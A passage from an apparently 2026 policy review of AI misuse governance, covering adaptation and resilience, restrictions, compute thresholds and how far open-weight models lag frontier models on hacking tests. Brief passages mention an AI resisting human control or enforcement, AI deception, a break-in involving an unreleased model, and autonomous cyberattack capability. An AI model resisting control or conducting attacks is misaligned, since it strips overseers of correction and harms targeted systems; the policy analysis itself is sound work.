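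### When a better model can defend against a weaker one

Others conclude from the leaders' advantage that, if the best model can always defeat attacks made with older ones, the priority is to keep it in the right hands. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one of several uses of the buffer.

Software is a favourable case, because defenders can use an advanced model to find and repair a flaw before an attacker finds it with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues say this requires a large enough gap between the two models, which is more likely when the attacker is an individual than when it is a hostile state. The gap shrinks as models approach a performance ceiling, but a rich defender can partly make up for this by running many more copies of its model than the attacker can.

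Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Even with a very capable protein predictor, they may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. A vaccine also has to be tested in trials and manufactured before it protects anyone.

Defence also faces legal obstacles. A defensive system may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act on them without waiting for a person, which creates new risks. Protecting people from manipulation by AI might require monitoring their private messages. Pilz and colleagues therefore think governments may have to limit the spread of a capability if it strongly favours attackers, if nobody can control the models that have it, or if the defences would be too invasive.

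### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Many useful defences do not involve a better model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces how harm arises, from the development of a capability to its spread, its use, the initial harm and the wider impact. Controls on chips and on access to models act before the capability is used. The paper groups the measures that can come later into avoidance, defence and remedy.

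Their example is criminals who send AI-written emails to trick a company's staff into giving away access to confidential files. The company can avoid some attempts by making staff contact details hard to find, and governments can deter others by punishing offenders. The company can also defend itself by training staff and letting very few of them open the most sensitive files. If the criminals get in anyway, false documents planted among the real ones can reduce the value of what they steal.

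Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, find and compare possible responses, carry out the best ones, and measure the results to see what risk remains. They call a society's capacity to do this "resilience".

Screening orders for synthetic DNA, a defence that works whether or not the attacker used AI, is one example of how the cycle could work. Companies make DNA to order for laboratories, and someone who wanted to build a virus could order from them too. The cycle starts with a threat model, which sets out each step leading to the harm. Here, a chatbot teaches a novice how to make a pathogen, and the novice orders the DNA, assembles the pathogen and releases it. Uplift trials can test how realistic the first step is.

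The next task is to find a step that somebody can block at a reasonable cost. Ordering is a good candidate because a company can refuse the novice's order. Pilz and colleagues point out that screening could prevent an attack even if the knowledge needed for it were widely available. Screening would also let students keep learning virology from a chatbot, which they could not do if the developer had removed the subject.

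Companies would then compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who their customers were. Inspectors could place disguised test orders and count how many the companies filled. They might learn that attackers could evade screening by splitting an order between several companies or using one that did not screen. The cycle would then begin again with those problems. The rescinded 2023 US executive order on AI included rules on screening, but one country's rules cannot bind suppliers everywhere. If screening failed, Toner's other suggestions would still help: disease monitoring to detect outbreaks early, stockpiles of protective equipment, and factories ready to produce vaccines quickly.

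*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an introduction by one of the same researchers, cites road safety as a precedent. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles during the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even though that number kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all contributed.

The precedent suggests that adaptation can achieve a lot but can take decades. People had been driving for decades by 1970, and Bernardi and colleagues note that measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood. In hacking, the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in August 2026, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A software company can repair a flaw in that time, but replacing the computers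 in all of a country's hospitals would take longer.

### When to restrict a capability anyway

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell ask when a government or developer should restrict a capability instead of relying on later measures. They prefer later measures where possible because earlier restrictions tend to prevent more legitimate uses along with the harmful ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. For example, a developer that stops its image generator from making any sexual imagery affects far more people than a social network that removes non-consensual images.

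They think a restriction is most justified when some or all of three conditions hold:

1. Misuse would do especially serious harm.
2. Other measures would not work well enough by themselves.
3. The restriction can target misuse without affecting much else.

Help with making a pandemic virus clearly meets the first condition and may meet the second, since vaccines arrive late. A hosted model can come close to meeting the third if its developer blocks a small set of laboratory instructions and makes exceptions for verified scientists. Chip controls do badly on the third, because a country that can't get chips loses medical research as well as weapons research. They are therefore hard to justify as a way to prevent ordinary fraud, but may still be worthwhile where one failure could kill millions.

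### The defender's window of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as "preparation time" for defenders. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, uses the phrase "defender's window". An open letter with more than 100 signatories gave a similar warning in August, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Unlike companies that sell frontier models, AISI has no commercial reason to tell defenders that they need such models.

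The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away, according to *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026). *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes that the alliance's agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious users.

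Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, an arrangement that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, calls "differential access". There is some evidence that they used the time well. According to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These figures come from the model's developer, and they cover what suppliers did, not whether hospitals and other users have installed the patches, which they must do to be protected.

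Critics object that this kind of buffer helps too few people. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* notes that only a few hundred approved organisations had access to the American models most capable of hacking, and that nobody drawing up such a list can predict whom attackers will choose next. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the company plans to extend access to more infrastructure providers and maintainers of open-source software, and expects to face the same problem in other fields.

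In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) proposes letting defenders everywhere use the best hosted models while companies watch for abuse. He argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own more chips and can check their software before releasing it. He thinks serious attackers avoid hosted models, which companies monitor, and use modified open-weight models instead. If he is right, keeping a hosted model from most of the public wastes part of the buffer, because it holds back more defenders than attackers. His objection does not apply in the same way to a chip control that slows the next open-weight model, although he also wants American companies to release more open-weight models. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that restrictions may draw money and attention away from improving security.

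Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has become less sure of his position. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* criticised the argument that society would not be ready in time for an open-weight model as good as Mythos. After researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. His best guess was that work on repairing the internet had sped up. He took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working, although responders would be just as overstretched if they had too little time.

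### Where a buffer would not be enough

Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. She would not be optimistic about society's chances if AI progressed so fast that several new threats, an economic upheaval and an international crisis all arrived within a few years. Even one threat could do enormous damage if the buffer were very short or if operators of power grids and water systems found it too hard to change how they work.

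Forecasting may also give less warning than she hopes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. A defender who had planned by that trend would have had about seven months less to prepare than expected, which is at least as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Toner also warns that someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The capability would then be widely available as soon as anyone knew about it, leaving no buffer for defenders. Controls on chips and training could not help, and defenders would have to rely on precautions they had already taken that do not depend on predicting a particular attack, such as backups and plans for restoring power.

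Finally, Toner limits her argument to misuse. People have long adapted to criminals and terrorists using new tools, but they have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves, and she is less hopeful that adaptation would work there. Bernardi and colleagues do apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which institutions hand more and more decisions to AI. They suggest limiting automation in high-stakes work, requiring human approval for important decisions, and creating powers to remove a harmful AI decision-maker. These measures work only if people can still enforce their rules, which an AI that resisted them might prevent. Pilz and colleagues add that a model nobody can control would be hard to use for defence, and that even if its developer decided not to deploy it, somebody else would be increasingly likely to build one as costs fell.

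## The case that present harms need other remedies

Toner and others who hope for a buffer would still rely partly on controls on chips and models. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would rely on them much less. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which changes society over decades and stays under human control. They expect most of its harm to come from people and organisations that use it to pursue their own interests. They therefore want governments to strengthen whatever those users might attack or exploit, and to reject nonproliferation, which in their usage includes chip export controls, licences for powerful models and bans on open weights.

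### Defending the target

Suppose a criminal wants passwords from a company's staff. AI can help read their social media profiles, choose targets and write each target a convincing email, but a marketing department might ask for the same things. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that only the criminal's own software connects the steps, so the model receives a request for a persuasive email with no information about its purpose. They conclude that developers can't reliably make models refuse misuse without also making them refuse honest customers.

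Upstream controls act even further from the crime. To prevent phishing, a limit on training would have to stop models from writing good emails, which existing models already do. Spam filters and browser warnings act on the fraudulent message or website itself. Security companies developed them against human fraudsters, and they work no matter which model, if any, wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor call most of their proposals "no regret" policies because the proposals would be useful however AI develops. These include early warning systems, compulsory incident reports, legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government. They are more cautious about encouraging open-weight releases, which they think would help defenders and competition but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

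A reader can accept these policies without accepting that AI is a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that premise but says the conclusions may be right, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries get better at attacking. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) also wants resilience at the core of national AI strategy, for the sake of competitiveness.

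### One chokepoint and a lead of months

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about the economy, but argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. They replied in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restriction relies on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train models, a society that has neglected its other defences will have little protection. Even without such a breakthrough, they estimate that publicly available models trail frontier models by a few months at most.

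A government that wanted to do better than that would have to keep extending its controls. It would need to restrict open-weight models, and then even ordinary paid access to capable hosted ones. It would also need continuing authority over which models companies release, and perhaps over what research they publish. Kapoor and Narayanan challenge supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. Their concern had some basis. In May they considered a rumoured American scheme of voluntary testing before release fairly mild, but by October Conner was calling the resulting system "de facto" licensing.

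They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. This is true of copying a model or matching an older one, but much less so of training the next frontier model. Their argument therefore works best against attempts to keep a known capability from the public, and less well against a ban like Barnett's on large training runs.

Allowing only a few companies to build powerful models could also create new weaknesses. More products would depend on the same models, so an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product that uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer researchers would also have the deep access to models that safety research requires.

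### When an intervention is extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

1. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.
2. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

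An intervention may have only one or two of these marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification needs to be. They also consider a precautionary restriction more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative, such as resilience, could deal with the risk.

Chip export controls arguably have the first two marks, since they act before any harm and affect every buyer in a country. But Kapoor and Narayanan call them "a modest intervention", because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods to protect a lead in innovation. They object that the controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public while open-weight models and paid access are available. Like Toner, they can accept chip controls for one purpose and reject them for another.

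They also give examples of governments that restricted too much. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later officials undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. Governments can misjudge a technology, but encryption was never likely to kill thousands of people at once, so these cases are weak evidence about a capability that could.

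### What a model adds

A government should know how much danger a model adds before restricting it. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues propose a test of this "marginal risk" in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The test compares the risk from an open-weight model with that from a baseline, such as search engines, older software or closed models. An open model that gives accurate information about a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia.

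The test has six steps, which they apply to sexual images that someone makes of a real person without consent:

1. **The threat.** Individuals and online groups make such images of public figures and of people they know.
2. **The risk without open models.** People have long used Photoshop for this, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques.
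3. **The defences without open models.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
4. **The evidence of added risk.** Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and share the result, which people without technical skills can then use. There have been several real incidents.
5. **The ease of new defences.** Many of these models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so keeping them out of circulation is not generally feasible. Authorities and platforms can still act against versions tailored to this purpose and against the images themselves.
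6. **The uncertainties.** Users may move to anonymous or encrypted services where nobody can find the images.

They conclude that open models add considerable risk here and that defence seems hard, so the test doesn't automatically favour open release. But chip controls can't reach this harm, because the abuser needs only a laptop and a copy of the model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of this analysis. Those six may still be right, but they hadn't shown that open models increase the risk. A finding can also become outdated. In early 2024 the same test suggested that open models added little risk when used to search for software flaws, partly because nobody had shown that criminals were using them successfully. That finding relied on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between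 attackers and defenders, which is much less safe to assume at the end of 2026.

The choice of baseline also matters, because if developers compare each release only with the previous one, every model may add little risk even though the series adds a lot. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of. Such dangers are a large part of what worries supporters of controls on training.

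### Training compute as a measure of danger

Most laws on frontier models use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, calls the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She thinks the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work.

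Part of her evidence is that small models have overtaken much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with about 4.5% as many weights. On a public leaderboard, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion weights rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. But training compute depends on how much data a model processes as well as on its size. A small model trained on far more text may have used as much compute as a large one, so these comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem.

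Her stronger objections are about what training compute doesn't measure. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same amount of compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it search tools, longer documents or more time for each question, which adds little or nothing to its training compute. The 2023 US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded that threshold sixfold but was not clearly more dangerous than earlier models.

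Hooker also objects to the priorities behind the thresholds. When she wrote, no model in use met the executive order's general threshold of 10^26 operations, but some were already producing toxic text and leaking private data. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warns that thresholds could divert people working on AI safety from such near-term risks. Hooker wants governments to specify which future dangers they have in mind. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that is adjusted to each year's models, and combine compute with other measures in a risk index.

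Defenders of thresholds accept some of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call compute an imperfect tool that regulators should combine with others, such as tests of what a model can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

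Changes in how developers train models have since made the measure less reliable. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same model after further training in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on a test of difficult science questions, while o1-high, which had more time to think, scored 77%. The extra training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. Distillation, in which one model learns from a stronger one's outputs, also makes the measure less reliable, because rules typically don't count the compute that went into the stronger model.

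Running a model for longer can have a similar effect. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as one above it, although older models may not be able to use that much extra compute well. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute threshold imposes duties based on inference. Fixed thresholds also apply to more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

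The alternatives also have problems. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that usage data may measure risk well but can be hard to collect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as anything no more than a year behind the best, but regulators can't apply that definition before a model exists. Epoch AI still considers compute useful because companies decide roughly how much to use before training, and auditors can check the amount afterwards.

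These criticisms matter less for a threshold that selects models for testing than for one that forbids training. Testing a harmless model wastes some of a regulator's time, and the regulator can add other criteria to catch dangerous models trained with little compute. Under a ban, developers can get round the law with any method that gets more capability from less training compute.

### Regulating uses and sectors

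Many scholars and campaigners focus first on people AI already harms. Narayanan and Kapoor mention discrimination, mass surveillance, worse working conditions and the decline of the free press, and say that such risks matter far more than catastrophic ones if AI is a normal technology. Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat*, a response to a US Senate plan for AI, collects 206 sources on existing dangers and says these dangers fall hardest on historically oppressed communities. The AI Now Institute's *Featured Work* page for November 2026 reports that the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction and recommends the rigorous methods that risk assessors already use.

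The *AI Accountability Agenda* of Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, turns this view into a legislative programme. It aims to give workers more power, protect children's privacy and safety, prevent biased AI from violating civil rights, and put people first in health care. It also aims to limit the effects of data centres on energy and the environment, and to share the wealth that AI creates. Only the proposals on data centres concern the hardware behind AI, and they aim to limit pollution and energy use, not to control what models can do.

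Rules of this kind apply to a decision or a product. If an employer's software rejects applicants because of their race, the harm to them is the same whether the software is a frontier model or a simple formula. Regulators can also respond to what a product does in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of driverless cars, where Cruise fell behind the more cautious Waymo in large part because it lost a licence.

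Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this worked less well for social media. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the car failed, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators were slow to act. Some uses of AI, such as companion chatbots, may be equally difficult. They also warn against treating a whole sector as high-risk, because an insurer might use AI to decide claims or only to read scanned forms.

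Governments can regulate uses and frontier models at the same time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British policy, recommends rules for frontier models to complement rules on uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that general-purpose models need their own rules because they carry a risk of catastrophe that software for a single task does not. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument offers little support for opposing all AI regulation. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

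### Money, agencies and time

A president can restrict a handful of AI companies with one order. To make a country more resilient, Congress must pass laws and provide money, and agencies must work together and help thousands of schools, hospitals and businesses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this, calling it "hobbled by decades of accumulating veto points and creeping proceduralism". As of May 2026, they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides supported, such as transparency and auditing.

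They reply that governments will need to get better at ordinary policymaking for later technologies too, and that neglecting it now will make the damage worse when restrictions fail. This is a good reason to start, but it doesn't show that governments would finish the work in time. If a government can't yet protect its hospitals, a restriction that delays attackers for six months may be worth having.

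Kapoor and Narayanan are hopeful about software because defenders have adapted to powerful bug-finding tools before. Fuzzers feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into other software to make it fail, and symbolic execution engines work out which inputs lead to each part of a program. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing and funded much of the tools' development.

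The comparison is encouraging but inexact. Someone who finds a crash with a fuzzer usually still has to work out how to exploit it, whereas the Carnegie report documented models that both found and exploited flaws. The entrepreneur Steve Blank argues in *Anthropic Mythos* that Anthropic's model gives attackers a temporary advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect a smooth transition either. They recall that 15-year-olds could once bring down major shopping sites, and say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are now at real risk.

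They would pay experts to look for flaws in these systems and extend bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) beyond technology companies. They also accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run and that well-designed testing before release could give defenders more time. Their position on hacking is therefore close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer.

### Where no defence is known

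The argument for resilience is least convincing where nobody knows which defenses to strengthen. Kapoor and Narayanan can point to DNA screening and tracking dangerous materials as defenses against biological weapons, but they have less to offer against an AI that resists human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against relying on gradual trust alone, because one of the models involved was not yet a product. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that stronger security at the target would help against a rogue model as much as against a human hacker.

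They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They distrust numerical forecasts of AI catastrophe because there are no similar past events or precise models to base them on. They also think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

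But astronomers knew when the asteroid might arrive and could keep measuring until then. With AI, the decisive evidence might be the behaviour of a model that developers should not have trained. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence, and they advise governments to be ready to change course. A government could do so by controlling future training, but it could not take back any open-weight models that developers had already released.

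## How long a new capability stays with the developers who trained it

The capability lag is the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it appears in open-weight models or on ordinary hardware. In 2026 the best open-weight models were three to ten months behind frontier models on most tests. Training an equivalent model on a small cluster would mean waiting years for better methods, but few people need to train one if they can download it.

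### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure how far a new open-weight model trails by finding when its score was first matched by a closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on its release five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

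Epoch AI, which runs the index, has published two averages for how far open models lag state-of-the-art closed models. *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts it at four months from January to May 2026, with an average gap of 8 points.

Those two numbers are less consistent than they appear. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. New models raise the frontier in jumps, so a gap in points doesn't convert exactly into a gap in time. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, a spread equal to about nine months of progress. A change from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models are falling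 further behind.

The newest measurement also falls within this range. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

All these figures measure gaps that have already closed. For example, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it matched several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached 4.3 months earlier. As of October 2026, no open-weight model had matched the score that Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved in April on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. That gap had lasted six months, and it won't be included in the averages until an open-weight model closes it.

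### Longer lags on private tests

Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, either on purpose or by leaving its questions in the training data. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks suggests that this greatly affects the measured lag between closed and open-weight models. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and timed how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each one. About 110 measurements gave a lag of four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. On both sets, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

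The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar difference in a single model's scores. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing faults in real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a test that Z.ai could not have trained for.

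Easy tests also hide a lag. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, but scores this close to the maximum show almost nothing about how far apart the models are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one fixed set of benchmarks to compare models from different years for a related reason, which is that each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

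The gap between closed and open-weight models may be wider on ordinary work than on benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. No model was reliably good enough. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Epoch AI also tested how well models understand photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and the open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test.

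### The AI Security Institute's study of hacking

The most detailed public study of one dangerous ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each of which may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, including finding flaws in software, attacking websites and breaking ciphers. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need:

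- 18 for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for an apprentice with one to three years' experience
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

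The other part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it takes 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

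AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025. The newer range slightly understates the lag of DeepSeek's model, which must have been more than seven months behind on the network attack.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

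AISI gives the network result less weight than the results on narrow tasks because it had only a few such simulations. It can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The network had no defenders watching it, and setting off an alarm didn't count against a model. AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full ability, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The results cover only hacking, and they can't be used to predict how soon an open-weight model will repeat the unusually large advance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched all came out before April.

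### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious result is running code of the model's choosing on the target. The best closed models did this for about 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 did it for none. The institutes didn't estimate a lag in months from these results, but CAISI had measured GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April, at 41% on the same benchmark. Kimi K3 was therefore at least three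 months behind OpenAI when its weights were due for release.

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, compared with six or seven out of ten for the best closed models. Someone using a weaker model can therefore succeed once before that model's average score catches up. If Kimi K3's true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who made 20 independent runs would have an 88% chance of at least one success. On a real network, the failed runs might alert the defenders first.

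Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, only two months after GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company decided to hold back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had kept the same base model and got every improvement from post-training, the training that follows pretraining.

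Epoch AI scored GLM-5.3 at 160 on its hacking index, above GPT-5.4 from March (157) but below GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), both from April. In October, Epoch AI concluded that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models, which had reached 171 by then.

This lag depends on the date used to measure it. At the end of August, when the weights were due, GLM-5.3 was about four to six months behind, which agrees well with AISI's estimate. By October the lag had grown, because no better open-weight model had replaced GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. They wrote this in September, five months after announcing Mythos Preview. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but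 Epoch AI's scores also put the two models fairly close together.

### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

Published lags understate how long a capability stays with its developer, because they start when a model is released and the developer has had it for longer. The internal research model in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, had not gone on sale, so a list of released models would have omitted it. Outside defenders gain nothing from the time before release unless the developer shares the model or warns them.

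Tuning to benchmarks also makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Distillation may do the same, because the weaker model may learn only the abilities that the stronger one's outputs display. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this explains Kimi K3's weak results in hacking, but it is only a hypothesis.

Other errors make open-weight models look worse than they are. Researchers with private test questions often rent an open-weight model from an independent hosting company that promises not to store their data, and faults in the host's software can lower the model's scores. Such faults could account for part of the longer lag on private tests. CAISI avoided the problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, and checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks. It also used a prompt that Z.ai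 recommended for mathematics, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. An evaluator who skipped these steps would find a longer lag. Researchers also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score.

The official hacking tests may overstate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones for a criminal's purposes. CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to find out the most they could do. The public versions of those models block some requests, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

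### From a server to a gaming computer

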